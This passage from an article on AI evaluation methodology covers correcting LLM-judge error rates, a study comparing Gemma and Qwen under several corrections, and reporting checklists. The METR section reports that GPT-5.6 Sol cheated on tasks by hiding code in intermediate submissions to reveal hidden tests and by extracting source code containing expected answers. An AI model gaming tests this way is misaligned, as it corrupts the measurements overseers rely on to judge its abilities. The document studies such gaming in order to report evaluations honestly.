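Measuring *τ* and *f* once and applying them to every system reduces the expense of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains valid for a system with a different accuracy, but only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, a condition that differential error violates.

A shared correction also cannot fix a wrong ranking. It subtracts the same *f* from every pass rate and divides by the same positive *J*, so the leading system stays ahead and the gap widens. In the example above, suppose the evaluator pools equal numbers of labels from both systems and gets *f* = 0.15 and *J* = 0.75. The corrected scores are 54.7% for A and 61.0% for B, so B's false lead grows from 4.8 points to 6.3.

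Using separate error rates for each system gives the right scores, 60% for A and 55% for B, but with 1,000 candidates and 400 calibration labels per system, A's lead is 5 ± 8.7 points. PPI++ with 400 random labels per system would reduce the margin to about ±5.3 points, which is still slightly too wide to name a winner, though the evaluator would no longer confidently name the wrong system.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

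| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the false lead 2.6 times as large. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

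Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, *ΔJ*. If the interval for *ΔJ* excludes zero, as it did in biology, shared calibration is indefensible. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify shared calibration, because in mathematics the interval included zero and the shared correction still gave the wrong model a confident lead.

An evaluator should compare *τ* and *f* separately as well as checking *ΔJ*, because *τ* and *f* can rise together and leave *J* unchanged. Suppose a judge has *τ* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.15 on one system's answers, and *τ* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.05 on another's. *J* is 0.80 for both, but if each system is right half the time, their pass rates are 55% and 45% because the judge is more lenient towards the first.

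### Regrade, correct, give bounds or discard

Regrading is the best choice when somebody has found a specific fault and the records contain enough information to correct the scores, as the tau-bench logs did, because it removes the error instead of estimating its average effect. The evaluator should first check that the regrading reproduces verdicts already known to be right.

Statistical correction is for errors that nobody can fix individually, such as a judge's occasional misreadings. It requires labeled outputs from each system being compared and a *J* well above zero. There is no agreed minimum for *J*, but the variance formula shows whether the margin of error will be narrow enough for the decision.

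If the evaluator knows the error rates only roughly, bounds are more defensible than a single corrected figure. Suppose the pass rate is 54%, *τ* is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, and *f* is between 0.02 and 0.10. The lowest possible accuracy comes from the two highest rates and the highest from the two lowest:

(0.54 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 52% and (0.54 − 0.02)/(0.85 − 0.02) = 63%

These bounds leave out sampling error, which would widen them. They are good enough to go ahead if the decision requires a system that is right at least 40% of the time, but not if it requires 60%.

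A score should be discarded if *τ* may be no higher than *f*, if the records needed to repair a known fault are missing, or if the bounds are consistent with either answer to the question the evaluation was meant to settle. The runs may still be useful, for example for finding faults in the oracle.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, faced this choice in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

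The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. As with truncated outputs, each rule rests on a different assumption about a missing result, in this case what the model would have done without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

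Regrading can't resolve this, because the records show that the model cheated but not whether it could have done the work honestly. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success. The evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Quoting only the 11.3-hour figure is misleading because it depends on a scoring convention. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve the post.

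### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use a model judge. Extended to other oracles, it asks for the following:

- The raw pass rate and the number of candidates, even if the headline figure is a corrected one.
- The method of correction and the quantity it estimates, whether one system's accuracy or the difference between two.
- *τ*, *f* and *J* for each system, with intervals and the number of labels behind them.
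- Where the calibration labels came from, and whether the systems share them.
- What each margin covers, such as the choice of tasks, the calibration labels or repeated runs of the judge.
- The versions of the tasks, grader and judge.
- The score under every reasonable treatment of cheating, missing verdicts and disputed answers, if the choice changes the conclusion.

An evaluator comparing two systems should give a margin of error for the difference between their scores. If both systems attempted the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate this margin from the paired results, because separate intervals for each score don't account for both systems facing the same easy and hard tasks. The evaluator should also keep the outputs, logs and verdicts so that anyone who later finds a fault can regrade the runs.
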